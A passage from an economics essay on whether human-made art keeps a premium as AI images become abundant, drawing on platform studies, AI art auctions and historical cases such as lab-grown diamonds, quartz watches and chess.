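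Painters with lower costs would stay in the market longer. If all 100 could live on $50, they would stay until AI pictures outnumbered theirs by more than five to one. But an AI picture costs almost nothing to make, so dishonest sellers could easily keep adding more.

The damage also depends on the size of the premium. If buyers valued AI pictures at $95, the average value could never fall below that, and false labels would not drive out any of these painters. The experiments with real payments found no clear premium for games or stories, so false labels may do little harm there. They could do more harm in the markets for pop songs, or for gifts whose buyers care who made them.

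De Cooman argues that reliable information would let human and AI art each keep a place in the market. But accurate labels would not protect painters from honest sellers with much lower costs. In the example, if such sellers offered plenty of AI pictures for $1 each, a buyer who wanted one picture would gain $39 by buying an AI one. That buyer would therefore pay at most $61 for a human one, which is less than any of the original painters needs.

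Akerlof's model also assumes that buyers know how common lemons are, but Chen and colleagues' participants thought humans had made 77% of their favourite pictures, when the true share was 44%. If they valued pictures as in the example and trusted their own guesses, they would offer an average of $86 for favourites that were worth $67 to them. This overestimate would keep painters in business for longer, but it would also reward dishonest sellers whose pictures people liked most.

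The art market has survived centuries of forgery, partly because experts authenticate valuable works. Buyers who have followed a painter for years, or visited the studio, also have evidence besides the picture itself. The lemons problem should therefore be worst for inexpensive work by artists the buyer doesn't know, because an expert's opinion would cost more than the picture.

### Proving that a person made it

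Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, require labels on certain AI-generated content, but a dishonest seller has an incentive to leave the label off. If human work is certified instead, the people who have to prove how it was made are the ones who benefit from the proof, but they also have to pay for it.

A certificate needs a definition of human work, which is difficult to write when people use AI for part of the work. De Cooman proposes borrowing the "substantial transformation" test from customs law, which uses it to decide where goods made in several countries come from. For a picture, the test would be whether a person made the free and creative choices that copyright requires. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) proposes asking whether the human contribution is part of what the buyer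 is paying for. By that standard, a client who pays for a lawyer to take responsibility for a contract could still get that if AI drafts it, but a machine could not supply what someone pays for in a hand-thrown pot.

Buyers may be stricter than either test. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auctions by Mandel and Imas in which even slight AI involvement disproportionately lowered the value of artworks. An artist who used AI only to try out colours would have a strong reason to hide it. Participants in Horton and colleagues' study were more forgiving of work made jointly by a person and AI.

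It is hard to prove that a person made a work. An illustrator described in Publishers Weekly drawing a personal badge for human-made work in a few minutes. The badge expresses the illustrator's values, but a dishonest seller could copy it just as quickly. A label informs buyers only if it is harder for dishonest sellers to get than for honest ones.

Visible flaws have the same weakness. Dean (2026) reports in *AI art is making artists embrace something digital art spent years avoiding* that digital artists are bringing back imperfections, much as Veblen's contemporaries came to admire irregular handwork. Viewers seem to respond to such signs. In the picture test, people whose explanations mentioned excessive polish, such as "too perfect", usually guessed AI. But image generators can produce rough edges too, and people will have more reason to use them that way if buyers pay for imperfections.

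Records of the process are better evidence. *Milan Art Institute's Epic AI Error* (Seemel, 2024) describes how an art school wrongly presented Seemel's waterfall painting as AI-made. Seemel had work-in-progress images to prove otherwise. Such records help only if buyers look at them, and they may become less convincing as AI gets better at faking them.

Platforms can check work on behalf of many buyers. Cara, a portfolio site, bans AI-generated submissions, and Foley (2026) reports in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that a larger rival has also begun to act. McGurk and Khachaturov treat Cara as early evidence of a separate market for human art, though not of a lasting price premium. They want proof of human work to be portable, so that artists don't depend on one platform. They also want it to protect artists' privacy, because artists might otherwise have to accept constant surveillance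 to prove that they did their own work.

### Hand-painted copies of AI pictures

Some people pay a human to remake a picture they know AI made. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*, published in December 2026, describes customers who take AI-generated images, music and designs to creative professionals. Some were happy with the AI version but wanted a person to be involved. One company, Art & See, turns AI images into physical artworks. The article is anecdotal and cannot show how common this is.

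These customers have already seen the design and like it, so they can't be using human work as a clue to its quality. They may value the painter's effort, or want a single canvas that nobody else has. They may also prefer real paint to a screen or a print, in which case a robot's painting would do as well.

Newman and Bloom thought two things make originals valuable: the artist's creative performance and the artist's physical contact with the work. A hand-painted copy of an AI picture has the physical contact but little of the creative performance, since the painter did not devise the image. The customer may supply some of that creativity. Fortune (2024) described an earlier and more personal version of the practice by Sydney Swisher, a painter in Illinois, who used the image generator Midjourney to combine personal photographs with descriptions of a memory when planning paintings on old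 fabric. The memory and the brushwork were Swisher's own, whereas a commissioned copyist may not know why the customer wanted the picture.

TechRadar connects the trend with "human washing", a term for brands that exploit the appeal of human craft, sometimes while hiding their own use of AI. The customers who commission copies aren't deceived, but a later buyer could be. Even with a truthful certificate that a person painted the canvas, a buyer who cares who thought of the picture would still need to ask where the design came from.

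## Market data: image platforms and art auctions

Some image platforms require contributors to disclose their use of AI and penalise those who lie. Their records show how human-made pictures fare beside AI ones over months, among people who want pictures for their own use rather than for a study. But nobody assigns the pictures at random, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without AI.

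### Stock images

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Contributors must label any image made even partly with AI. The platform suspends the accounts of contributors it catches lying and removes all their images. Mainly because of copyright, it still bars AI from "editorial" images, which include news pictures and pictures of real brands.

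This exception gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a separate market. AI images could enter the market for "tennis ball", for example, but not the one for "Starbucks".

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the open markets with the change in the branded ones. Suppose that contributors used to upload 100 human-made images a month in each kind of market, and that uploads then fell to 90 in the open markets but rose to 110 in the branded ones. The method assumes that uploads in the open markets would also have risen to 110 without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is 90/110 − 1, or about −18%. A before-and-after comparison of the open markets alone would give −10%. The −18% estimate is correct only if both kinds of market would have changed in step without AI. They did so before the announcement, which makes the assumption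 plausible but doesn't prove it.

| Estimated effect from the seventh month after the announcement | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Active contributors per month | +89% | −22% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sold | −4.8 percentage points | −5.6 percentage points |

The paper's introduction gives increases of 78% in new images and 39% in sales, but those are logarithmic coefficients, which convert to the 119% and 48% in the table. Even the converted figures are approximate, because Goldberg and Lam added one to each monthly count before taking logarithms, which distorts percentages when the counts are small.

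The researchers measured quality with a model trained on earlier sales to predict how likely an image was to sell. The average score of new images rose by about half a point, from 49.4. AI images account for most of the rise, but human-made images also scored slightly higher, apparently because the contributors who left had made weaker ones. New images became about 6% more varied on the paper's main measure, although the human-made ones became slightly less varied.

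These buyers had no financial reason to choose AI images, because they pay a subscription for a set number of images and the platform charges the same for each one, however it was made. They could also see the labels and filter their searches by them. Yet sales of human-made images fell by more than the number of new ones did, so each was less likely to sell. Any preference these customers had for human work was often too weak to outweigh whatever they liked about the AI images.

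They may still have had such a premium. Suppose an editor needs a picture of a frustrated driver at a petrol pump. An AI image of that scene is worth $10 to the editor, and a photograph of it would be worth $11, so the human premium is $1. If the closest photograph on the platform shows a cheerful driver and is worth only $8, the editor will choose the AI image. Human-made images can therefore lose sales because AI images offer a wider choice, even if nobody's premium has changed.

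Buyers of stock images are also unlikely to pay a large premium for human-made ones. An editor illustrating an article about petrol prices will probably never think about the photographer. Sales of human-made images fell by just under a third both in markets that mostly showed people and in those that didn't, though one might expect buyers to feel more attached to photographs for which a real person posed.

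The comparison group has weaknesses. Before the policy, buyers took 82% of new images in branded markets and 24% in the others, so the two groups already differed considerably. If photographers reacted to AI by moving to branded subjects, uploads there would have risen, making the fall elsewhere look larger than it was. Goldberg and Lam tried to allow for this possibility by giving more weight to the branded markets whose images least resembled those in the open markets, and found largely similar results.

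For their sales figures, Goldberg and Lam also assumed that every sale happened in the month the image was uploaded, because the data show whether an image had ever sold but not when. When they spread the sales over later months in a more realistic pattern, total sales rose by only 13%, while sales of human-made images still fell by 34%. The loss to human contributors is therefore better established than the growth of the market.

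### Illustrators on Pixiv and DeviantArt

Pixiv is the largest platform for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. People look at pictures there for pleasure, free of charge, and often follow particular artists. Artists try to attract attention and then earn money from it through subscriptions, commissions and books.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) examined what happened there after NovelAI, a writing tool, added an image generator on 3 October 2022 (*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*). By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. The generator could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next, which matters little for a single picture. Kim, Jin and Lee therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

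Illustrators active before the launch uploaded 10.1% fewer posts, relative to comic artists. This comparison cannot show whether comic artists also cut back, but if they did, the full effect on illustrators was larger. Posts fell 14.3% among illustrators who usually linked to a site where they sold work or subscriptions, and about 15% among the most prolific 1%. The least prolific half uploaded about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches or details.

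Viewers can bookmark a post to save it to their own collection. New bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the statistical model. They fell most for franchises where AI pictures were most common. The pattern for uploads was similar but weaker, and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.075).

Human illustrations can lose bookmarks even if viewers like them as much as before. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched mainly to AI, but illustrators who joined the site using AI uploaded about 15 posts a month, roughly ten times as many as established illustrators. If AI pictures fill a fifth of the page, someone who spends half an hour a day on the site will see fewer human pictures and bookmark fewer of them.

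In the first few months after upload, human illustrations still received more bookmarks than AI ones, about 75 a month compared with 63. The difference may reflect a preference for human work, since Pixiv labels AI-made pictures. But both figures cover only artists who were active before the launch, and those who took up AI tended to be newer to the site, so they may have had fewer followers.

DeviantArt, another large art site, gave artists a further reason to upload less when it launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and by default included members' pictures in the training data. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists had already protested, stopped posting or closed their accounts. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts, none of whom used AI. After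 the launch, the digital artists published 21% fewer works than the comparison with craft makers would predict. A simpler model gave a fall of 12%, which was not statistically significant.

Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but only 6% fewer on Instagram, a drop small enough to be chance. They seem to have kept making pictures but stopped posting some of them on a site they no longer trusted. Before the launch, works they posted on both sites had drawn more likes and comments on Instagram than works they posted only on Instagram. This gap did not change significantly afterwards, so they do not seem to have withheld their best work in particular from DeviantArt.

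### Fewer human works, or less demand for them?

If artists withdraw for reasons of their own and buyers' tastes stay the same, the remaining human works should sell more easily. On the stock-image platform they sold less easily, so at least some buyers must have switched to AI. But uploads of human-made images had already dropped by about 14% in the first six months after the announcement, when there was little competition and contributors were mostly reacting to what they expected.

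DeviantArt is the clearest case of a fall in supply without a comparable fall in demand. Lin found no significant decline in views or downloads per work, or in the prices that digital artists charged for high-resolution copies. Some of these estimates are too imprecise to be reassuring, and the one for downloads is consistent with almost any change. The estimate for "favourites", DeviantArt's nearest equivalent to a bookmark, is more precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 12%, which excludes a loss as large as the one on Pixiv. The prices are harder to interpret because artists set them, and only 252 artists sold such copies.

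| Platform | Supply of human-made work | Response of buyers or viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Stock images (Goldberg and Lam) | 20% fewer new images | Each image less likely to sell, at an unchanged price |
| Pixiv (Kim and colleagues) | 10% fewer posts by illustrators | About 30% fewer bookmarks per illustration |
| DeviantArt (Lin) | 21% fewer works by digital artists | No clear fall in views, favourites or asking prices |

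Lin's artists may have kept their audience because they were unusually well known. DeviantArt had featured work by every one of them in its daily selection, while the Pixiv data cover the whole site. If so, this fits the idea that people value a connection to a maker they know, though artists may also keep an audience simply because their pictures are good.

All three platforms first admitted or attracted large numbers of AI pictures in 2022 and 2023, and the Pixiv analysis stops in March 2023. Image generators have improved a great deal since then. The technical obstacle that protected comic artists was a limitation of the tools at the time.

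### AI art at auction

Buyers at art auctions usually expect to own something that nobody else has, so exclusivity and provenance should matter more to them than to people who license a stock image or bookmark an illustration. A few AI works have sold for large sums at auction.

| Date | Work and auction house | Estimate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | *Edmond de Belamy*, by the collective Obvious (Christie's) | $7,000–$10,000 | $432,500 |
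| November 2024 | *A.I. God*, a portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da (Sotheby's) | $120,000–$180,000 | $1,084,800 |
| March 2025 | *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A*, by Refik Anadol (Christie's) | $150,000–$200,000 | $277,200 |

The French collective Obvious made *Edmond de Belamy* with an algorithm it had trained on historical art. An anonymous telephone bidder paid more than 40 times the estimate, according to *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* (Dobush, 2018). The drama concerned Obvious's use of code that Robbie Barrat, a young artist, had shared online.

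Ai-Da is a robot with a human face, cameras for eyes and an arm that can paint. Fortune (2024) reported that its portrait of Turing, more than two metres tall, was the first work by a humanoid robot to sell at auction. Morris (2024), in *Art made by humanoid robot sells for $1 million at auction*, took the $1 million price as a sign that collectors had accepted AI art. The price record still stood in mid-2026, according to aiplusinfo's *What Is the Most Expensive Piece of AI Art?* (2026), a less authoritative source than the auction reports.

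Christie's sold Anadol's work in *Augmented Intelligence*, its first auction devoted to AI art, held online from 20 February to 5 March 2025. The auction is more informative than the two record prices because it offered 34 lots by many artists at the same time. It brought in $728,784, with Anadol's work accounting for 38% of that. Half of the lots that sold went for about $10,000 or less.

Accounts differ on how well the Christie's sale did. Artdaily's *Augmented Intelligence totals $728,784 at Christie's* (2025) reports that the sale beat expectations and that 37% of registrants were new to Christie's. Daily Sabah (2025), carrying a report by Agence France-Presse, called the results mixed because 14 lots drew no qualifying bid or sold below their low estimate.

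The full list of prices in van Heerden (2025), *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art*, supports the less favourable account. Six of the 34 lots had no reported bid, and eight sold below their low estimates. But the listed prices include Christie's 26% fee, which estimates conventionally exclude. Without the fee, 14 of the 28 lots that sold were below their low estimates. The low estimates for all 34 lots total about $806,000, well above what buyers paid even with the fee.

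### What the bidders paid for

By 2024 anybody could generate an AI portrait of Turing for a few cents, so whoever paid a million dollars for Ai-Da's must have wanted something the others lacked.

One such thing is its place in history. Sotheby's could offer the first work by a humanoid robot only once. *Edmond de Belamy* had a similar appeal in 2018. If bidders had been paying mainly for what the algorithm could do, other early works made with similar methods should also have sold well. At Christie's in 2025, a work by Barrat and the painter Ronan Barrot, estimated at $10,000 to $15,000, received no reported bid. One unsold lot proves little, since bidders may have disliked the work, but it fits the view that the buyer in 2018 paid for a historical first.

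A named artist also matters. Van Heerden points out that Christie's headed each lot with an artist's name and usually a year of birth, and presented AI as a tool the artist had used. Anadol, whose work made the most money, was already famous for installations built from large collections of data. Van Heerden argues that even Ai-Da fits this convention. The robot has a face and a style of dress and gives opinions in interviews, so people can treat it as an author, and audiences can watch it draw.

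Most of the lots at Christie's were digital tokens, but many came with a print, tapestry, sculpture or painting. *Golden Breath*, an image generated by an AI system called Keke, came with a version that a group of British painters had made by hand in acrylic and oil. The lot sold for $21,420, slightly above its high estimate, which suggests some demand for hand-painted copies of AI pictures. Van Heerden sees the objects as a way to give a digital image the permanence and history of an original.

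A work with a good story and many bidders could still sell for little. Alexander Reben's *Untitled Robot Painting* was the centrepiece of the Christie's sale. A robot painted it in New York during the auction, adding one square inch for every $100 bid, up to $1,728,000. According to Ocula, it had attracted 33 bidders by the day before the close, more than any other lot. It sold for $8,190, and the buyer got a small handprint on an almost empty canvas.

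A price far above the estimate doesn't show that novelty is responsible either, because estimates are only an auction house's guesses. In November 2026 Christie's sold *La Barque*, a Monet measuring 2¾ by 3½ inches, for nearly $7 million against an estimate of $300,000 to $500,000 (Artdaily, *Christie's New York Marquee Week Live sales total $967.2 million*, 2026). That is more than nine times what the entire AI auction made. Part of the painting's value must come from Monet having painted it, since a machine could easily produce a copy of the same size.

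The AI auction records complicate the idea of a human premium. In most labelling experiments, people rated a picture lower when they thought AI had made it, but at Sotheby's, the machine's authorship was the main attraction. These findings are compatible if buyers value a rare and interesting history and machine authorship provided one in 2024. It can't do so once robot portraits are common. The sales therefore support historical provenance as a source of value, but they give no reason to expect high prices for AI pictures in general.

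### The art market as a whole

If cheap AI images were raising or lowering the value of human art, the effect might eventually appear in total art sales. Art Basel (2026) puts global sales of art and antiques in 2025 at $59.6 billion, up 4% after two years of decline but still below the 2022 peak. Dealers accounted for $34.8 billion of this and public auctions for $20.7 billion, and most of the rest came from private sales by auction houses.

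None of these totals counts AI art separately. The full study, *The Art Basel and UBS Art Market Report 2026* (McAndrew, 2026), classifies works by medium and period, not by whether the artist used AI. The closest category is digital, film and video art, which made up 5% of fine art dealers' sales by value in 2022, 1% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. This category includes films and digital drawings made without AI, and it leaves out much AI art, because a robot's oil painting would count as a painting and a framed AI image as a print. Only 11% of dealers sold anything in the category, so a few successful galleries could change the figure considerably.

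The identifiable AI works are far too few to affect the totals. The entire *Augmented Intelligence* sale accounted for about one dollar in every 28,000 spent at public auctions in 2025. Christie's live sales in a single week of November 2026 came to $967.2 million, more than 1,300 times the *Augmented Intelligence* total.

Auction sales of Impressionist and Post-Impressionist art rose by 47% in 2025 and those of Old Masters by 30%, while sales of contemporary art were flat. AI may have contributed indirectly, if collectors are turning to pictures that were certainly made by people and whose supply cannot grow. That choice would make sense under Bradford's argument about the last Stradivarius.

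There are simpler explanations that don't require collectors to have thought about AI. McAndrew attributes the pattern among dealers to caution, since buyers prefer established names after the boom in very new art that ended in 2022. Auction totals also depend on which collections come up for sale, and several large ones did in 2025. *A spate of auction records can't conceal a soft market* (Brady, 2026) describes Impressionism as a comfort to buyers while the contemporary market remains depressed, and mentions the large volume of Impressionist works coming from estates.

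Any effect of AI is more likely to show up in sales of inexpensive art, because an AI print is a more realistic substitute for a $300 watercolour than for a Cézanne. Auction sales of works below $50,000 fell by 2% in 2025, but dealers with annual sales below $500,000 reported double-digit growth on average. Neither figure separates living painters from dead ones or originals from prints, and much inexpensive art sells through craft fairs and social media without a dealer.

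### What prices can reveal about values

A market price depends on how many works are for sale as well as on how much people want them. Suppose that 100 people each want one picture and that good AI pictures are cheap and plentiful. Thirty of these people would pay $50 more for an equally good human-made picture, and the other 70 don't care who made it. If painters have to sell 40 pictures at a single price, at least ten must go to people who don't care, so human-made pictures can cost no more than AI ones. If painters offer only 20, the 30 people who prefer them compete and the price difference rises to $50.

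Each person's values are the same in both cases, but the marginal buyer, the person whose willingness to pay decides whether the last picture sells, is different. If human artists continue to withdraw, as they did on all three platforms, a price premium for human work could appear or grow without anyone caring more about human work. The absence of a premium today would also not show that nobody cares about it.

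At an auction, the price depends mainly on the two keenest bidders. The sale of Ai-Da's portrait shows that at least two people were willing to pay roughly a million dollars for it, but not what everyone else thought of it. Richer people also have more influence on prices. Only 1% of dealers' transactions in 2025 were above $1 million, but such sales have a large effect on the totals.

Prices are even harder to interpret when buyers hope to resell. A collector who doesn't care who made a picture may pay extra for a human-made one because they expect later buyers to care. Another may buy an early AI work as a bet that museums will one day want it. These prices reflect guesses about what other people value, and the guesses can be wrong for years.

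Each market's rules also affect how a human premium can appear in its data. The stock-image platform charges one price for everything, so a premium could appear there only in which images sell. On a site where prices can vary but sellers need not disclose AI, some of what buyers pay for "human" pictures goes to mislabelled AI work, so the recorded price partly reflects what deceived buyers paid.

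Repeat sales could separate some of these influences. Suppose Ai-Da's portrait is auctioned again after robots have painted thousands of others. If it still fetches a million dollars while the later portraits sell for very little, its place in history is the most likely reason. If its price falls along with theirs, the first buyer probably paid for a novelty that has worn off.

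## Earlier goods that machines made cheap, and economic models of what stays scarce

Image generators have been good for only a few years, so the experiments and platform data can't show what happens to a valued skill after decades of abundance. Older machines offer some evidence. Factories, cameras and computers each took over something people had valued for its rare materials or the skill it required, and the markets for diamonds, watches, portraits and chess have had longer to adjust.

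### Diamonds from a laboratory

A lab-grown diamond has the same chemical and physical properties as a mined one, so the two are close to the pair of identical silver spoons that Veblen's comparison lacked. In the second quarter of 2026, the analyst Edahn Golan's wholesale price index for lab-grown diamonds was 96% below its 2018 level, according to JCK's *Lab-grown diamond prices show signs of stabilizing* (2026). Randall (2026), in *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms*, puts the price of a good lab-grown stone at about $450 and that of a mined stone of the same specification at $2,800 to $3,200.

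Mined diamonds have lost value too. The average price of a standard one-carat mined diamond fell from $8,007 in September 2021 to about $3,898 in September 2026. Prices in September 2021 were at a post-pandemic peak, so lab-grown stones may not have caused the whole fall. The mining company De Beers estimates the drop from the peak at only 20–30%, although IDEX Online's *Natural Prices Down 20-30% from Pandemic Highs, says De Beers* adds that the trade's own index of polished prices was at one point down more than 40%.

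People still buy mined diamonds, but they pay less for them. IDEX Online's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?* reports that in the first half of 2026, De Beers sold 13% more carats than a year earlier, at an average price 32% lower. A survey that Randall cites found lab-grown diamonds in 61% of the engagement rings sold in 2025.

Cutters shape both kinds of stone, so craftsmanship cannot explain why some buyers still pay six or seven times as much for a mined one. Exclusivity explains part of the pattern. As Imas and Madarász's model would predict, mined stones lost value once other people could get a perfect substitute. Prices of mined stones above two carats, which are much rarer, have begun to rise again. The remaining buyers may also value provenance, in this case that the stone formed in the earth, or hope to resell it.

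### Watches after quartz

In 1969 the Japanese company Seiko launched the first quartz wristwatch at $1,250, about the price of a small car. Within a decade it had cut the price to 2–3% of that. Works in Progress' *The survival of Swiss watches* explains that a quartz watch drifts by a few seconds a month, while even the best mechanical watches drift by seconds a day. A manufacturer can now buy a complete quartz movement for about 60 cents.

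Swiss exports of mechanical watches fell from 40 million in 1973 to three million in 1983, according to FEE, an American foundation that promotes free markets. Employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. Quartz may not have been the only cause. The trade magazine Europa Star argues that the rapid rise of the Swiss franc set off the crisis by making Swiss watches more expensive abroad.

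The industry then recovered in value but not in volume. *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013) shows that Switzerland's share of the value of world watch exports fell from 55% to about 30% in the decade after quartz arrived, and was back at 55% by 2008. Mechanical watches led the recovery. Their share of Swiss watch exports rose from under half to almost three quarters in the ten years to 2011, according to *Huge success of mechanical watches* (Simonet, 2012). Switzerland shipped 14.6 million watches of all kinds in 2025, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025*. The Hour Markers, a watch website, calculates that this was about half the number in 2011, and that watches priced above 50,000 francs made up 1.4% of units but 37% of export value.

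Mechanical watches are now less accurate than quartz watches, so buyers can't be treating their complexity as evidence of good timekeeping. Some sellers emphasized handwork instead. Jean-Claude Biver, a former Omega executive, bought the dormant Blancpain brand with a partner in 1981 for 22,000 francs and promised that it would never make a quartz watch. Its sales reached 56 million francs in 1991.

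But a mechanical watch can be made with little handwork. Nicolas Hayek, who took charge of the merged company that owned Omega and Longines in 1983, moved production into a few automated plants and made even the prestigious brands share movements. Many buyers were therefore paying for an old mechanism and a famous name. The concentration of value in very expensive watches suggests that exclusivity matters most, but it can't be the only attraction. Some people simply like the mechanism, and mechanical watches with export prices below 500 francs drove the growth in volume in early 2026, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026).

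### Portraits after photography

Until inventors in France and Britain announced the first practical kinds of photography in 1839, anyone who wanted a likeness had to pay an artist. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* retells a well-known, possibly apocryphal story in which the English painter J. M. W. Turner saw an early photograph that year and declared, "This is the end of Art."

He was nearly right about painters of miniature portraits. Their customers mostly wanted a small, accurate picture of a relative, and within a generation photographers had taken most of that trade. Many miniaturists became photographers themselves or coloured other people's photographs by hand. Rich families, universities and heads of state continued to commission large oil portraits. The evidence is weaker than for watches, because most portraits were private commissions that left no sales statistics.

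Most portrait sitters seem to have valued the painter's skill for the good likeness it produced, and they stopped paying for it once a camera could supply one. The customers who remained wanted something the camera had not made cheap, such as a particular painter's interpretation or the distinction of being painted at all. Attitudes to effort can also change. Early critics complained that a photographer only had to push a button, yet museums now hang photographs beside paintings. Viewers apparently learned to appreciate other kinds of work, such as choosing the moment and the light.

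### Chess after computers

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A free program on a phone now plays better than any human, so excellent moves cost nothing.

Human chess has still grown. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. Online play, the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* all contributed, so the figure doesn't show that computers made chess more popular, but they clearly did not destroy it. The world championship prize, however, was smaller in 2024, at $2.5 million, than in 1990, when Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million, and inflation makes the gap much larger.

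Far fewer people watch programs play each other, although the programs play better chess. Spectators want to know which person will win and how the players cope with the pressure, much as Dutton thought listeners admire a pianist's feat. Of these cases, chess best fits an interest in the maker, but it is also the least like buying a picture. A chess game is a contest, so a player who secretly takes a move from a computer is cheating, whereas a machine-made picture can decorate a wall perfectly well. Most Chess.com members also play rather than watch, so their number is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for another person's work.

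### The trades that disappeared

These four cases are a biased sample. Watches and chess are famous partly because they survived, so a reader who generalizes from them will overestimate the odds of survival. Works in Progress mentions some trades that fared worse, such as London's lamplighters, the ice harvesters of New England and Western Union's telegraph operators. Raffaelli names fountain pens, streetcars and vinyl records as other old technologies that found new buyers, but a list of revivals can't show how often revival happens. A fair estimate would start with all the trades that machines entered in, say, 1900, regardless of what happened next, and count how many still had paying customers a century later.

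The Swiss industry recovered its share of export value, but more than half of its companies had collapsed and most of its workers never got their jobs back.

The goods that failed were not things people displayed or gave as presents. Customers bought ice to keep food cold, which a refrigerator also does, and few knew who had cut it. Watches, diamonds and portraits are things that people wear, give or show to guests. This evidence suggests that a stock photograph of a petrol pump is more likely than a wedding portrait to lose its market, as cut ice did.

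### Rank and relative cost

Economists have tried to say more generally what stays scarce when machines make most things cheap. Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth can supply more food and cars, but not more of what he called positional goods, such as the best address in town or a place at the top of a profession. One person can rise in rank only if others fall. In a group of ten, someone who climbs from seventh place to third pushes four people down one place each.

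Lab-grown diamonds seem to be an example of this. JCK reports that demand for one-carat lab-grown diamonds has slowed as two- and three-carat ones have become affordable. Some buyers may just like larger stones, but others may want a ring that stands out, and lower prices only increase the size they need for that.

Positional goods can be machine-made. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, discusses "contest goods", such as legal services, marketing and weapons, whose value to a buyer depends on how much rivals have. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each buy ten hours of AI legal work, and their chances of winning depend on their shares of the total. If both buy twenty hours instead, their shares stay the same, but an extra hour now changes them only half as much. Each company will therefore pay about half as much per hour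 for twice as many hours, so spending on the lawsuit does not change. Spending would fall if further legal work stopped affecting the verdict. Hirsch's argument explains why AI cannot put everybody in first place, but people could compete for first place using only machine-made goods.

Another American economist, William Baumol, developed the idea of *cost disease* in the 1960s, initially working with William Bowen on the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago. Suppose an hour of work produces either one chair or one haircut, so the two cost the same. Machines then let a worker make ten chairs an hour. Barbers will leave the trade unless they earn as much as chair-makers, so the price of a haircut rises to ten chairs. A haircut takes no more labour than before, and households can afford more of both, but work that nobody has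 automated becomes more expensive compared with work that machines have made more productive.

Baumol's reasoning does not guarantee that people will keep buying the more expensive service. It also assumes that barbers could earn more in other jobs. If machines replace chair-makers altogether, there is no rising factory wage to push up barbers' pay. The price of a haircut then depends on how much people want a human barber and how many people offer to be one.

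### Imas's argument about richer buyers

Alex Imas's *What Will Be Scarce?*, published in April 2026, gives a reason why people might keep buying. Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services where a human's involvement is part of the value. These include live performance, craft, teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality.

The argument depends on how tastes change with income. As food became cheaper and incomes grew, Americans spent more on manufactured goods and then on services, so the share of them working on farms fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent 4.3 times as much as those in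 the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas adds that the wish to own what others cannot have, which the experiments on exclusion measured, is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with other people.

Concert sales fit the argument. A record 159 million people went to shows by the promoter Live Nation in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026). But rich people's spending on services is ambiguous evidence for a human premium. A family that pays for a tutor or a restaurant meal may simply want good teaching or good food, which until recently only people could provide. Imas estimates that the relational sector employs nearly 50 million Americans. No one will know how many of their customers would insist on a person over an equally good machine until such machines are common.

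### When a household spends more on human work

A household that spends $1,000 a week might buy 100 automated goods at $8 each and spend the other $200 on human-made goods and services, such as pottery and piano lessons. If the price of automated goods then falls to $4, how much the household spends on pottery and piano lessons depends on how many more automated goods it buys.

| Automated goods bought at $4 each | Spending on automated goods | Left for human-made goods |
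|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $600 |
| 150 | $600 | $400 |
| 200 | $800 | $200 |
| 240 | $960 | $40 |

When the price of automated goods halves, the household spends more on human-made goods only if it buys fewer than 200 automated ones, which is less than double what it bought before. Imas expects this because people eventually have enough automated goods. But tempting new AI products could lead the household to more than double its purchases of automated goods and spend less on human-made ones.

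The example also assumes that the household keeps its income. If AI takes over one parent's job and the weekly budget falls to $750, a household that buys 150 automated goods has only $150 left for human work, less than it spent at the start. Imas recognises this danger and says the argument works best for rich countries. More spending also need not mean more human work, because if the potter is already working full-time, an extra $200 may just double the price of the pots.

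Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a similar condition for a whole economy. In Song's model, people divide their resources between an automated good, a good in fixed supply, such as land in a desirable place, and everything else. If everyone cares equally about the fixed good relative to everything else, then

p × S = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

The left side is the total rent on the fixed good, which is its price p times its quantity S. M is the economy's total resources, and qX is the part that goes into automated goods. The ratio β/γ measures how much people want the fixed good relative to everything else. If β/γ is 1 and M is 100, a fall in qX from 40 to 20 raises the rent from 60 to 80. If people instead buy so many more of the cheap automated goods that qX rises from 40 to 55, the rent falls from 60 to 45.

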